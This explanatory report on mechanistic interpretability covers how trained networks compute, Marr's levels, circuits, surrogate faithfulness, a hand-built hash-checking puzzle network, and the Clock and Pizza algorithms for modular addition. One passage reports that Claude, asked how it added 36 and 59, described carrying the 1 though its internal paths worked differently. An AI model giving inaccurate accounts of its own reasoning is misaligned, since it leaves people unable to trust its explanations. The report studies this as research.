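# What it takes to understand a trained neural network, beyond predicting its outputs

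## What is the difference between what a network computes and how it computes it?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by putting numbers through layers of simple arithmetic. Neural networks run today's chatbots, image recognisers and translation systems. Engineers set up a training process that adjusts the network's numbers until its answers come out right, but they do not write the steps by which it reaches those answers. A person can therefore know what answers a network gives without knowing how it arrives at them. Mechanistic interpretability is the field of research that tries to find out how. Its results bear on an older philosophical question about what understanding a system adds to predicting it accurately.

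### Layers, weights and training

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant called a bias, and applies a simple fixed rule to the total. A common rule replaces any negative total with zero. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and bias b, the neuron then produces

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

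The number a is the neuron's activation. Weights stay fixed once training is over, while activations are temporary and change with every input.

Some networks are small enough that we can read how they work from their weights, which nobody can do for a network with billions of weights. For example, one small network has two inputs, x and y, and two neurons whose activations are added to give the output. The first neuron has weights 1 and −1, so it computes max(0, x − y). The second has weights −1 and 1, so it computes max(0, y − x). For the inputs 7 and 4, the activations are 3 and 0, and the output is 3. For 4 and 7, the activations are 0 and 3, and the output is again 3. The network computes how far apart two numbers are, and it does this with one neuron that is active when x is larger and another that is active when y is larger.

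Language models, the networks behind chatbots, first split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token becomes a list of numbers, which the layers revise using the tokens before it, through an operation called attention. The list for "bat" may at first reflect both the animal and the sports equipment, then only the equipment if "baseball" came earlier. The last layer produces a raw score, or logit, for every token that could come next. A standard formula turns logits into probabilities (two candidates with logits 3 and 1 get about 88 and 12 per cent). The highest-scoring token counts here as the network's output.

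Before training, the designers choose an architecture, which specifies how many neurons there are, how they connect, and which fixed rule each applies. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) describes an architecture as defining a set of networks that differ only in their weights and biases, and training as a search through that set. A learning algorithm compares the network's answers on training examples with the right answers, computes a measure of error called the loss, and changes the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this many times. For a language model, the right answer is the token that came next in the original text.

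In its basic form, the loss depends only on the network's answers, so two settings of the weights that give the same answers get the same loss, even if they compute those answers differently. Some training schemes also penalise large weights, which favours some methods over others without anyone choosing the method.

In this sense, a trained network is a program that nobody wrote. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, contrasts it with ordinary software in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). A video game character speaks a line because a programmer put it there, but when a language model summarises a financial document, he writes, nobody can explain at a precise level why it chose one word over another. People wrote the code that trains the network and the code that does the multiplying, but not the weights, which determine what the multiplying achieves. Whether having written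 that code already amounts to understanding the network is in dispute.

### Same answers, different steps

A mathematical function pairs each input with an output but doesn't specify how to compute that output. An algorithm is a procedure for computing it, and many algorithms can compute the same function.

Two people can compute the same product in different ways. One works out 17 × 24 as schools teach it, adding 17 × 4 = 68 and 17 × 20 = 340 to get 408. The other uses an ancient Egyptian method, doubling 17 repeatedly to get 34, 68, 136 and 272. Since 24 is 16 + 8, this person adds 17 × 16 = 272 and 17 × 8 = 136, which also gives 408. The two methods agree on every pair of whole numbers, so an observer who saw only the answers, however many, could not tell who used which method.

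Now suppose each person gets one step wrong. The first forgets that the 2 in 24 stands for 20 and multiplies by 2 instead. The second always leaves out the row for 16 when adding the rows.

| Problem | Correct answer | School method, tens treated as units | Doubling method, row for 16 left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 4 | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| 17 × 12 | 204 | 51 | 204 |
| 17 × 24 | 408 | 102 | 136 |
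| 17 × 40 | 680 | 68 | 680 |

The first person now fails on every two-digit multiplier. The second fails only when 16 is one of the powers of two that add up to the multiplier, as it is for 24 (16 + 8) but not for 12 (8 + 4) or 40 (32 + 8). Anyone who knows the procedure and the fault can predict these errors.

Psychologists have used errors to infer the procedures that produced them. In *Errors in Children's Subtraction*, Young and O'Shea (1981) wrote out subtraction as a set of small rules, then deleted single rules or added rules from other kinds of arithmetic. They compared the results with more than 1,500 problems that ten-year-olds had done. The altered rule sets accounted for about two-thirds of the errors that did not come from misremembered number facts, which is good evidence that many of the children were following a faulty procedure rather than guessing.

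A language model's answer also doesn't show how the model computed it. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers found two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and one that determines its last digit, which combine to give 95. Recalling a stored answer or carrying the 1 would have produced the same output. When asked how it got 95, Claude described carrying the 1. The researchers caution that their method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and may introduce artefacts. The two paths are therefore a partial account, but they fit poorly with Claude's explanation. Small networks trained on clock arithmetic offer clearer examples.

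We can prove that two methods of multiplication always give the same answer. For most tasks, though, nobody can check every input, so "the same behaviour" means the same on the cases somebody has tried. Keller and Eisenmann describe an example from 2023. In a standard test of whether someone can track another person's beliefs, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the right answer is that the character expects chocolate. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, passed tests of this kind. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, the model often failed to account for the change. It may have only matched a familiar pattern, but Pi and colleagues later found that many such errors disappeared once the text spelled out what a transparent bag implies. This suggests that the model failed partly because it didn't know that people can see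 what is inside a transparent bag. Both its right and wrong answers were therefore consistent with more than one explanation of how it produced them.

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, conclude that input-output mappings are generally not enough evidence about the mechanism that links input to output. They add that a test designed for people relies on assumptions about how people reach their answers that may not hold for a language model.

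The rest of this report uses "input-output behaviour" to mean which output a network gives for each input, however it computes that output. It uses "learned algorithm" to mean the steps a trained network takes to compute the output from the input.

### Marr's three levels

In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr gave the best-known version of this distinction. He held that fully understanding any information-processing system requires describing it at three levels. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why that problem is the right one. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs and the steps it takes to turn inputs into outputs. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

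Marr's example was a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, it adds prices because a customer who buys nothing should owe nothing and the order of the goods should not change the bill. At the algorithmic level, it may add decimal digits from right to left, carrying as needed. At the implementation level, it may use gears or a chip. The levels constrain one another only loosely, since the same procedure can run on very different hardware, which can also run other procedures.

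He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) apply the scheme to language models and give a sample claim for each level. A computational claim is that the model can complete sentences grammatically. An algorithmic claim would be that the model first finds the subject of the sentence, then works out whether it is singular or plural, then picks the matching verb. An implementation claim would be that a particular set of neurons encodes singular and plural. The learned algorithm belongs to the middle level, while weights and activations belong to the bottom one, with the computer chips beneath them.

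All three levels are hard to understand in a brain. With a language model, as Keller and Eisenmann observe, researchers know the hardware and the arithmetic completely, and they wrote the training objective themselves. They still lack the middle level, the algorithm, and He et al. think interpretability research has neglected the computational level too. Their view has some merit, because "predict the next token" does not specify which smaller problems a network has to solve to predict well.

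Two systems can compute the same thing in different ways. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) warns researchers who use AI models to study the mind that a model may solve the same task as people but use different representations, algorithms or search strategies.

### Features and circuits

Interpretability research includes more than mechanistic interpretability. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) classifies methods as behavioural if they treat the network as a closed box, varying the input and observing the output. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer what happens inside the network. It aims to specify the computation completely, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode, the mix of English and code that programmers use to sketch a program.

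A description like that needs units. Single neurons are poor units because many of them respond to unrelated things, such as pictures of cats and pictures of cars. The leading explanation is that networks represent more things than they have neurons, by giving each thing its own pattern of activity across many neurons. Researchers call the thing represented a feature, but their definitions vary. For He and colleagues, a feature is a meaningful, interpretable representation, such as an edge in an image or the Golden Gate Bridge. Bereska and Gavves require only that a feature cannot be split into simpler independent parts, and they allow for features that no human would recognise. The broader definition is probably safer, since nothing in training favours concepts that people have.

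A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections said to carry out one task. Amodei describes an early example from image recognition, in which a car detector combines input from wheel detectors that respond to the area below the car with other visual signals.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) contains an unusually complete example. In the programming language Python, a piece of text that opens with a single quotation mark must close with a single one, and likewise for double marks. The researchers trained small language models in which almost all weights were zero, then looked for the smallest circuit that could still choose the right closing mark. The circuit they found works as follows:

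1. It records single and double marks in separate channels.
2. Two neurons turn this record into two signals, one for "there is a quotation mark here" and one for which kind it is.
3. An attention operation skips the text in between, finds the opening mark and copies its kind to the end.
4. The network predicts the mark that matches.

When the researchers removed the rest of the model, the circuit still did the task, and when they deleted the circuit's few connections, the model failed. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, and the researchers could only partly explain harder behaviours, such as tracking a variable's data type.

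Finding a circuit and finding the algorithm it carries out are separate tasks. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats them as two phases, in which researchers first locate the parts responsible for a behaviour and then describe the procedure those parts carry out. The first phase gives an account at Marr's implementation level, and the second gives one at his algorithmic level. For example, a list of five channels and two neurons identifies a circuit, but researchers must still work out that the circuit stores which mark opened the text and repeats it.

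### Five proposed marks of understanding

Predicting outputs requires neither phase. Somebody could do it with a long record of past answers, or with a surrogate, a second and usually simpler model that imitates the first. Researchers have proposed five further abilities as marks of understanding:

- Intervening means changing a chosen part of the network and saying beforehand what will follow, as when Anthropic's researchers replaced "Texas" with "California" inside Claude and its answer to a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas changed from Austin to Sacramento.
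- Rebuilding means writing the learned algorithm out afresh, as a readable program or as weights set by hand, and getting the same behaviour without copying the trained network.
- Accounting for accuracy from structure means deducing from the weights how often the network will be right, instead of measuring it on a sample of inputs.
- Transferring means using the explanation on other networks or on new versions of the task, which *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats as something to expect of an algorithm that is meant to be general.
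- Teaching means conveying the algorithm to another person, who can then work with it unaided.

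## If every weight and every output is known, what is left to understand?

Anyone who has a network's files can read every weight, run the network on any input and record every activation. No biologist has this kind of access to a brain. Some researchers conclude that the experts who build neural networks already understand them.

### The case that nothing is left

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) state this view most strongly in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*. They think it is inappropriate at best to extend "mysterianism", the idea that people cannot understand the human mind, to a machine. They argue that engineers know the mechanism of a neural network because they designed and built it, and that engineers also know what it is for and which mathematical function they want it to approximate. Guest and colleagues accept that networks behave in ways nobody can predict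 or control, but say the same is true of pendulums and databases, which experts understand. In their view, people who say that nobody understands AI are not using "understand" in a technical sense, and help to sell the technology by making it seem mysterious.

Much of this is right. The philosopher Chirimuuta also observes that networks are not literally black boxes, because their builders know so much about their architecture and workings. The pendulum is a good example too. Physicists know the exact equations for a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from another, but tiny differences in how it starts soon lead to completely different motion. A physicist may understand it well and still be unable to predict where it will be in five minutes, so being unable to predict a system is poor evidence that someone doesn't understand it.

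But the builders' knowledge has a gap at the algorithm, the middle of Marr's three levels. Someone could know that both of the faulty multipliers described earlier were trying to multiply, and have a complete wiring diagram of both brains, without knowing that one multiplier leaves out the row for 16.

Understanding a single neuron doesn't fill the gap either, because neurons can together compute things that none of them could compute alone, and large networks have millions of them. The small network described earlier uses two neurons to compute the distance between x and y. A single neuron of that kind couldn't do this. Its total would have to be positive for the inputs 7 and 4, and also for 4 and 7, since the distance is 3 both times. The total for 5.5 and 5.5, halfway between, is the average of those two totals, so it would also be positive, but the distance there is 0.

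The two sides also use "understand" differently. For Guest and colleagues, experts understand networks if they know what kind of system a network is and what it can compute. Interpretability researchers want to know the procedure a particular network follows. A person can understand how alphabets work and still be unable to read a given inscription. Both uses are legitimate, and Guest and colleagues are right that experts understand networks in their sense. But the algorithm a large network has learned is still mostly unknown, and it isn't mystical to say so.

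### The training code, the weights and the arithmetic

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students learn what these lines do and can write variants for other problems. After training, the network has millions of weights, and the people who wrote the code can't explain how the network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights and the arithmetic.

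Lillicrap and Kording think that understanding requires a compact description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found such a short list for the board game Go, where any small set of rules leaves out much that would improve play. Image recognition looks similar. In 2019, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, to fewer than about 100,000 numbers, and people could not make sense of the compressed versions either. Lillicrap and Kording attribute this to the many arbitrary facts in the world. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them, but no general principle would let anyone work that out.

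If they are right, there may be no compact algorithm to find, which would be a serious problem for mechanistic interpretability. But the balloon argument doesn't show that there is none. A dictionary contains an enormous number of arbitrary facts, yet "find the word in alphabetical order and read the entry" explains how to use it. A network might likewise apply a short procedure to a large store of facts, but only experiments can show whether real networks do.

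In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use the name "Explanatory Optimism" for the conjecture that humans can understand all, or at least most, of what is important about how neural networks behave. They think mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless some version of this conjecture is true, and they leave the arguments for and against it to future work.

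They also explain why a complete record of the arithmetic is not enough. For the distance network with the inputs 7 and 4, the record is:

- First neuron: 7 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 3, and max(0, 3) = 3
- Second neuron: 7 × (−1) + 4 × 1 = −3, and max(0, −3) = 0
- Output: 3 + 0 = 3

This record is a formal proof that the output is 3. It doesn't mention distance, and anyone who wants the output for 9 and 2 has to start again. For a large language model, the record for a single token would have billions of steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such a record the "straightforward explanation". Every network has one for every input, but it is usually too long to be illuminating.

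They think a good explanation compresses what it explains. Shortness alone is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand. They compare this to zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that can convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything about why.

### A perfect table of answers

A predictor can be right about every input without showing which algorithm the network uses. The philosopher Ned Block made a similar point about intelligence in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He criticized the idea behind the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which.

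Block imagined a machine whose programmers had listed every sensible conversation that could take place in, say, an hour. The machine finds a conversation on the list that begins the way the current one has, then types the next line. It would answer any question as an intelligent person would, but only by searching the list. Block concluded that whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it processes information, even if its actual and possible behaviour is the same as a person's. He thought an intelligent system could process information differently from a human. If Martians behaved as we do but had a very different psychology, he wrote, it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they were intelligent.

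*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, rejects Block's explanation and attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour instead. The example applies to neural networks whichever explanation is right. A complete table of a network's inputs and outputs would let us predict every output, but would not even show whether the network itself worked by looking up stored answers.

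Such a table is also impossible to build for any language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make this practical objection to all purely behavioural explanations. There are so many possible inputs that a behavioural explanation must either leave out many of them or lump many different ones together, and either way it is likely to be unreliable on unfamiliar inputs.

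### Surrogates that work differently

A surrogate avoids the problem of size because it computes an answer for inputs that nobody has tried. Interpretability researchers use surrogates too. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) introduces a "replacement model", which replaces parts of a language model with a more readable component trained to imitate them. Anthropic's account of how Claude adds 36 and 59 came from this method, so it matters whether the replacement works the way the original does.

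Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a simple case in which it does not. The original is a single layer that takes a list of numbers and makes each one positive, using two neurons per number:

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Olah trained a surrogate for this layer, with a penalty for having many parts active at once. On varied data, the surrogate learned almost exactly the right neurons. He then replaced 5 per cent of the training data with copies of a single list, which had 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The surrogate developed a part that responds to this list. This part computes max(0, λ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b), where λ and b are numbers set in training, and adds the result to each of the first three outputs.

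If λ is 1 and b is 2, for example, the repeated list gives the correct output, 3 − 2 = 1, in all three places. The surrogate uses one active part instead of three, so the penalty is lower, but it has memorised the list, which the original never did. If the third number changes from 1 to 0.9, the original outputs 1, 1 and 0.9, while the memorising part on its own outputs 0.9 three times.

Olah's tentative remedy is to train the surrogate to match both the original's outputs and how those outputs respond to small changes in the inputs. In the original, changing the third number affects only the third output. The extra requirement removed the memorising part in the toy example, though Olah stresses that the work is preliminary.

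*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) describes another failure, in the type of surrogate used for circuit tracing. In a small logic network whose true circuit the researchers knew, the surrogate could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits that gave the same results. If that happened in a language model, an explanation might show "Dallas" leading directly to "Austin" when the model had computed "Texas" first.

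### A network that almost always outputs 0

Testing can also miss the only inputs that matter. The trading firm Jane Street published a neural network as a puzzle, weights included, and asked people to find out what it did. Jane Street's *can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes how a university student named Alex solved it. The network takes text and outputs a number, which is 0 for almost any text, including the puzzle's own example, "vegetable dog".

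Alex saw that all the weights were whole numbers, so somebody must have built the network by hand rather than training it. He began with the last two layers. They compare 16 numbers from the earlier layers with 16 fixed numbers. If v is the incoming number and x the fixed one, the network computes

max(0, v − x − 1) − 2 max(0, v − x) + max(0, v − x + 1)

For whole numbers, this is 1 if v equals x and 0 otherwise. If v is x + 2, for example, the result is 1 − 4 + 3 = 0. The last neuron adds up the 16 results and subtracts 15, so it outputs 1 only if all 16 numbers match.

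The earlier layers were much harder. Alex merged neurons that only passed a value along, which reduced the network from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but general-purpose solving software still couldn't find a text that would produce a 1. He then guessed that the puzzle's designer might have used a hash function, which turns any text into a string of numbers of fixed length and is very hard to reverse. He separately computed several common hashes of the text he gave the network, and the MD5 hash matched the activations in the second-to-last layer. The network calculates the MD5 hash of the text and checks whether it equals one stored value.

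The prediction "always 0" is almost never wrong for this network. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible MD5 hashes, so someone trying a billion random texts a second for a century would have roughly a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of seeing any other output. But the prediction contains no information about hashes. It would be just as accurate for a network that checked a different stored value, and perfectly accurate for one that ignored its input and always output 0.

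Alex also found a bug. For texts longer than 32 characters, the network records the length wrongly and computes the wrong hash. The error is visible in the activations but not in the output, which is 0 either way. Jane Street told him the bug was unintentional. The network's designers had set every weight themselves and still missed something about the algorithm that an outsider found by studying its internals.

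Even after Alex understood the network's algorithm, he did not know what text would produce a 1. To find it, he had to search through pairs of English words, and a list of the 10,000 most popular words was too short. This supports Guest and colleagues' point that experts can understand a system without being able to predict everything it does.

Unlike most interpretability researchers, Alex could guess at a designer's intentions. The research group Bau Lab sets puzzles with trained networks instead. The first two use small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Both networks are already 100 per cent accurate, and solvers have to work out which algorithm each one has learned.

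### Simplified models on new data

Researchers often study a large network by simplifying it and interpreting the simplified version. This assumes that both behave the same way on unfamiliar inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small transformers they had trained to close brackets. After "([", for example, the next closing bracket must be "]". The training texts used 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep.

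The trained networks seemed to follow a sensible algorithm in which the first layer computed how deeply nested each position was, and the second used this depth to find the most recent bracket still open. The networks were almost perfectly accurate on new arrangements of brackets, and about 75 per cent accurate when the nesting was deeper than in training.

The researchers simplified a network by keeping only a few main directions of variation in the lists of numbers that its second layer compares. With as few as four directions, the simplified model made nearly all the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, the original still did well, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. The researchers suggest that the simplification preserved coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions that the original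 needed for harder cases.

In another simplification, the researchers made the second layer attend only to the position with the highest score. This version matched the original except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. A researcher who relied on it would have overestimated how well the original handled unfamiliar cases, whereas the first simplification would have led to an underestimate.

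Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in networks they trained to complete Java code. The gap was largest when the network had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention component reduced agreement with the original network to 75 per cent on Java, and to as little as 61 per cent on languages the network had not seen. But they found no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting, so new data does not always expose a difference. All their networks were small, and they simplified only one component at a time.

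*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that interpretability methods can succeed locally and fail in use because the evidence supports a different claim from the one being made. For instance, two models' agreement on familiar data does not establish that they use the same algorithm. *Position* (2026) recommends changing the inputs so that likely shortcuts stop working but the proposed mechanism should still work, then checking whether the explanation still predicts the network's behaviour.

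A related problem is that the circuit researchers find can depend on the examples they use. *Certified Circuits* (2026) partly addresses this with a method that guarantees the circuit will stay the same under a limited number of changes to the dataset. The paper warns against treating the resulting circuit as a complete account.

Correct predictions about new data may not show that an explanation is faithful. In experiments with artificial tasks, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that a network's attention patterns on familiar data could reveal which rule it would follow on unfamiliar data, even when the network did not straightforwardly use those patterns to apply the rule. The patterns were traces of the algorithm, so they could predict its behavior without explaining how it worked.

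### What prediction can establish

Still, we would hesitate to say that someone understood a network if they could predict nothing about it. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2018) discusses a strict definition of transparency, called simulatability, that builds on this intuition. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and, in a reasonable time, do every calculation needed for the prediction. A large decision tree may pass because each input follows only one short path through it. But a big enough linear model would fail, despite the common belief that linear models are easy to interpret.

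Simulatability requires a person to follow the model's own steps, not just guess the right output. Yet a patient person could carry out the three lines of arithmetic for the distance network without noticing that the result is a distance. Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) proposes a more practical test, in which people predict the model's output from an explanation and an input. This makes explanations easy to compare in experiments, but someone could pass using a rule of thumb that has little to do with how the model works.

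Lipton doubts that prediction is all people want from an interpretation. The usual performance measures only compare a model's predictions with the right answers, so people who also ask for an interpretation presumably want something those measures leave out. He cites a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The rating was probably accurate, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. But if doctors had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, they might have withheld the treatment that kept the risk low.

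Researchers have also applied automated prediction tests to the inside of a network. In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short description of what a neuron in another language model responds to. GPT-4 then used the description to predict how active the neuron would be on each token of a text, and the researchers scored the description by how closely these predictions tracked the real activations.

Predicting activations is a harder test than predicting outputs. Someone who saw the intermediate numbers in a multiplication could tell whether a person had used the school method or the doubling method. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values also match the network's activations at each layer. They argue that if an explanation predicts the activations very well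 at every layer, and experiments that change those activations confirm what they represent, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the explanation to be badly wrong.

This argument is reasonable, but it depends on how finely the explanation divides the computation. Olah's surrogate matched the output of a single layer on its training data but computed it differently. A description of a single neuron, such as "active on French words", might also predict the neuron's activations perfectly even if nothing later in the network used them. To find out whether the network uses a neuron, researchers have to change its activation and see what happens to the output.

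## Can two networks give the same answers by different algorithms?

People can multiply by different methods, but networks trained on the same task might all learn the same algorithm. Researchers have studied this question most closely in small networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, because the count starts again at 12, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Other whole numbers can replace 12. For example, 100 + 20 = 7 modulo 113.

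Addition modulo 113 has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs, so researchers can run two networks on all of them and check whether their answers agree.

### A network that adds modulo 113

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of these pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to almost 100 per cent. Researchers call this late, sudden improvement "grokking".

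The network first looks up a list of 128 numbers for each of its two inputs. Nanda and colleagues examined how these lists change as the input goes from 0 to 112, using a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern down into waves of different frequencies. A wave of frequency 14, for instance, completes 14 cycles over the 113 possible inputs. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were present to any significant degree, and the later parts of the network made significant use of only five (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The attention, neurons and logits were also periodic.

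A cosine wave and a sine wave of the same frequency give the two coordinates of a point moving around a circle. The researchers concluded that the network places each number on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. They tested this with ablations, in which they removed parts of the computation or replaced them with formulas:

- Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the loss much worse, while deleting any other frequency did no harm.
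- Deleting everything except the five frequencies reduced the loss by 70 per cent.
- A formula with a single frequency closely matched the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons. Replacing those activations with the formula's values increased the loss by 3 per cent and didn't affect accuracy.
- The final weights read the neurons' activity along ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only these ten halved the loss. Removing them raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

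The improvements are less impressive than they look as percentages, because the loss was only 0.00000024 to begin with. But the network didn't need anything the explanation left out, which is good evidence for the explanation.

### The Clock algorithm

Later researchers named this method the Clock algorithm. For a modulus n and a frequency k, let w be the angle 360° × k/n. The algorithm then has four steps:

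1. Give the numbers a and b the angles wa and wb, and represent each angle by its cosine and sine.
2. Find the cosine and sine of the combined angle with two identities from school trigonometry:
   cos w(a+b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb
   sin w(a+b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos w(a+b−c), which equals cos w(a+b) cos wc + sin w(a+b) sin wc. The score is 1 when c is the right answer.
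4. Do the same for several frequencies and add up the scores.

On an ordinary clock, with frequency 1, each hour is 30°, so the angles for 8 + 6 are 240° and 180°. Their cosines are −0.5 and −1, and their sines are −0.87 and 0. The identities give a cosine of (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5 and a sine of (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, which is 2 o'clock. The algorithm needs no separate step for starting again at 12, because 420° and 60° are the same direction.

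The answer 2 gets a score of 1, but the answers 1 and 3 get 0.87, so a small amount of noise could change the result. A second frequency helps because at frequency 5, each hour is 150° from the next, so neighbouring hours are far apart on the circle.

| Hours away from the right answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at frequency 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
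| Score at frequency 5 | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
| Total | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The right answer now scores 1 more than the next best answer, instead of 0.13 more, because all the waves peak at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere. The effect is larger modulo 113. At frequency 14 alone, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. If the network's five frequencies were weighted equally, that wrong answer would score 1.4 and the right one would score 5. In the real network, a weighted sum of these five waves accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the logits.

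The network adopted this algorithm gradually during training. Nanda and colleagues found that it memorised the training pairs in the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, its loss on those pairs stayed flat, but deleting the five frequencies did more and more damage, because the network was coming to rely on the circles for answers it had previously memorised. It lost the memorised answers only after that, under a training rule that penalises large weights. Someone who watched only its answers to the training pairs would have missed the change of algorithm.

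### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, asked whether similar networks always learn the Clock. They trained transformers to add modulo 59 and compared an ordinary one with one whose attention they fixed to give every token the same weight. The change matters because the Clock has to multiply cos wa by cos wb. Attention can multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, whereas a layer of neurons can only weight its inputs, add them and apply a fixed rule.

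The network with fixed attention also placed the numbers on circles and learned to add them perfectly. According to Zhong and colleagues, it does this by averaging the two points, which gives the point halfway between them:

cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

On an ordinary clock, the midpoint of 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7 o'clock, and the midpoint of 0 and 2 lies in the direction of 1 o'clock. Both pairs add up to 2 on the clock, but their midpoints lie in opposite directions. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line from 1 to 7, and every other answer has its own line through the centre, so the network only has to find the line nearest the midpoint. The points nearest to a given line form two opposite slices of the circle, which is why the researchers called the algorithm Pizza.

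Finding the slice requires absolute values, which a pair of neurons can compute, as in the distance network described earlier. Because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, the method can double an angle without multiplying. For 8 and 6, the midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43), and 0.75 − 0.43 = 0.32. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45° gives 0.61. The point (0.32, 0.61) lies at 63°, and the nearest hour is 2 o'clock, at 60°. The circuit in the trained network is a more complicated version of this.

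The resulting score for an answer c is approximately

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos w(a+b−c)

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which depends on how far apart a and b are. The second is the Clock's score.

| Sum on an ordinary clock | 7 + 7 | 8 + 6 | 9 + 5 | 10 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock score for the answer 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pizza score for the answer 2 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 |

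The numbers 10 and 4 are opposite each other on the clock, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 9 and 3 is also the centre, but the first pair adds to 2 and the second to 0, so a single Pizza cannot distinguish the two sums. Modulo 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the algorithm is unreliable for pairs that are nearly so.

The network compensates by using several circles, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may not be on another. Accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, and to 91.4 per cent when they kept three. The network had three more circles, which worked best for pairs that were nearly opposite on the first three, and with all six it got every answer right. The ordinary transformer needed only three circles to do the same.

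### Telling the two algorithms apart

The two faulty multipliers described earlier failed on different problems, and those failures revealed their methods. The Pizza and Clock networks also fail differently when researchers damage them. With only one circle left, the Pizza network's accuracy falls to zero for certain differences between a and b, while the Clock network's accuracy doesn't depend on the difference. Zhong and colleagues also devised two tests for undamaged networks.

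One test, "distance irrelevance", measures how much the logit for the right answer varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by how much it varies over all pairs. The result is close to 0 if the difference explains most of the variation, as in Pizza. It was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the ordinary one.

The other test, "gradient symmetricity", requires access to the inside of the network. It compares how a logit responds to a small change in the list of numbers for a with how it responds to a small change in the list for b. The responses are the same if the network adds the two lists, but if it multiplies them, the effect of changing one depends on the other. The responses had a similarity of 99.4 per cent in the network with fixed attention and 33.4 per cent in the ordinary one.

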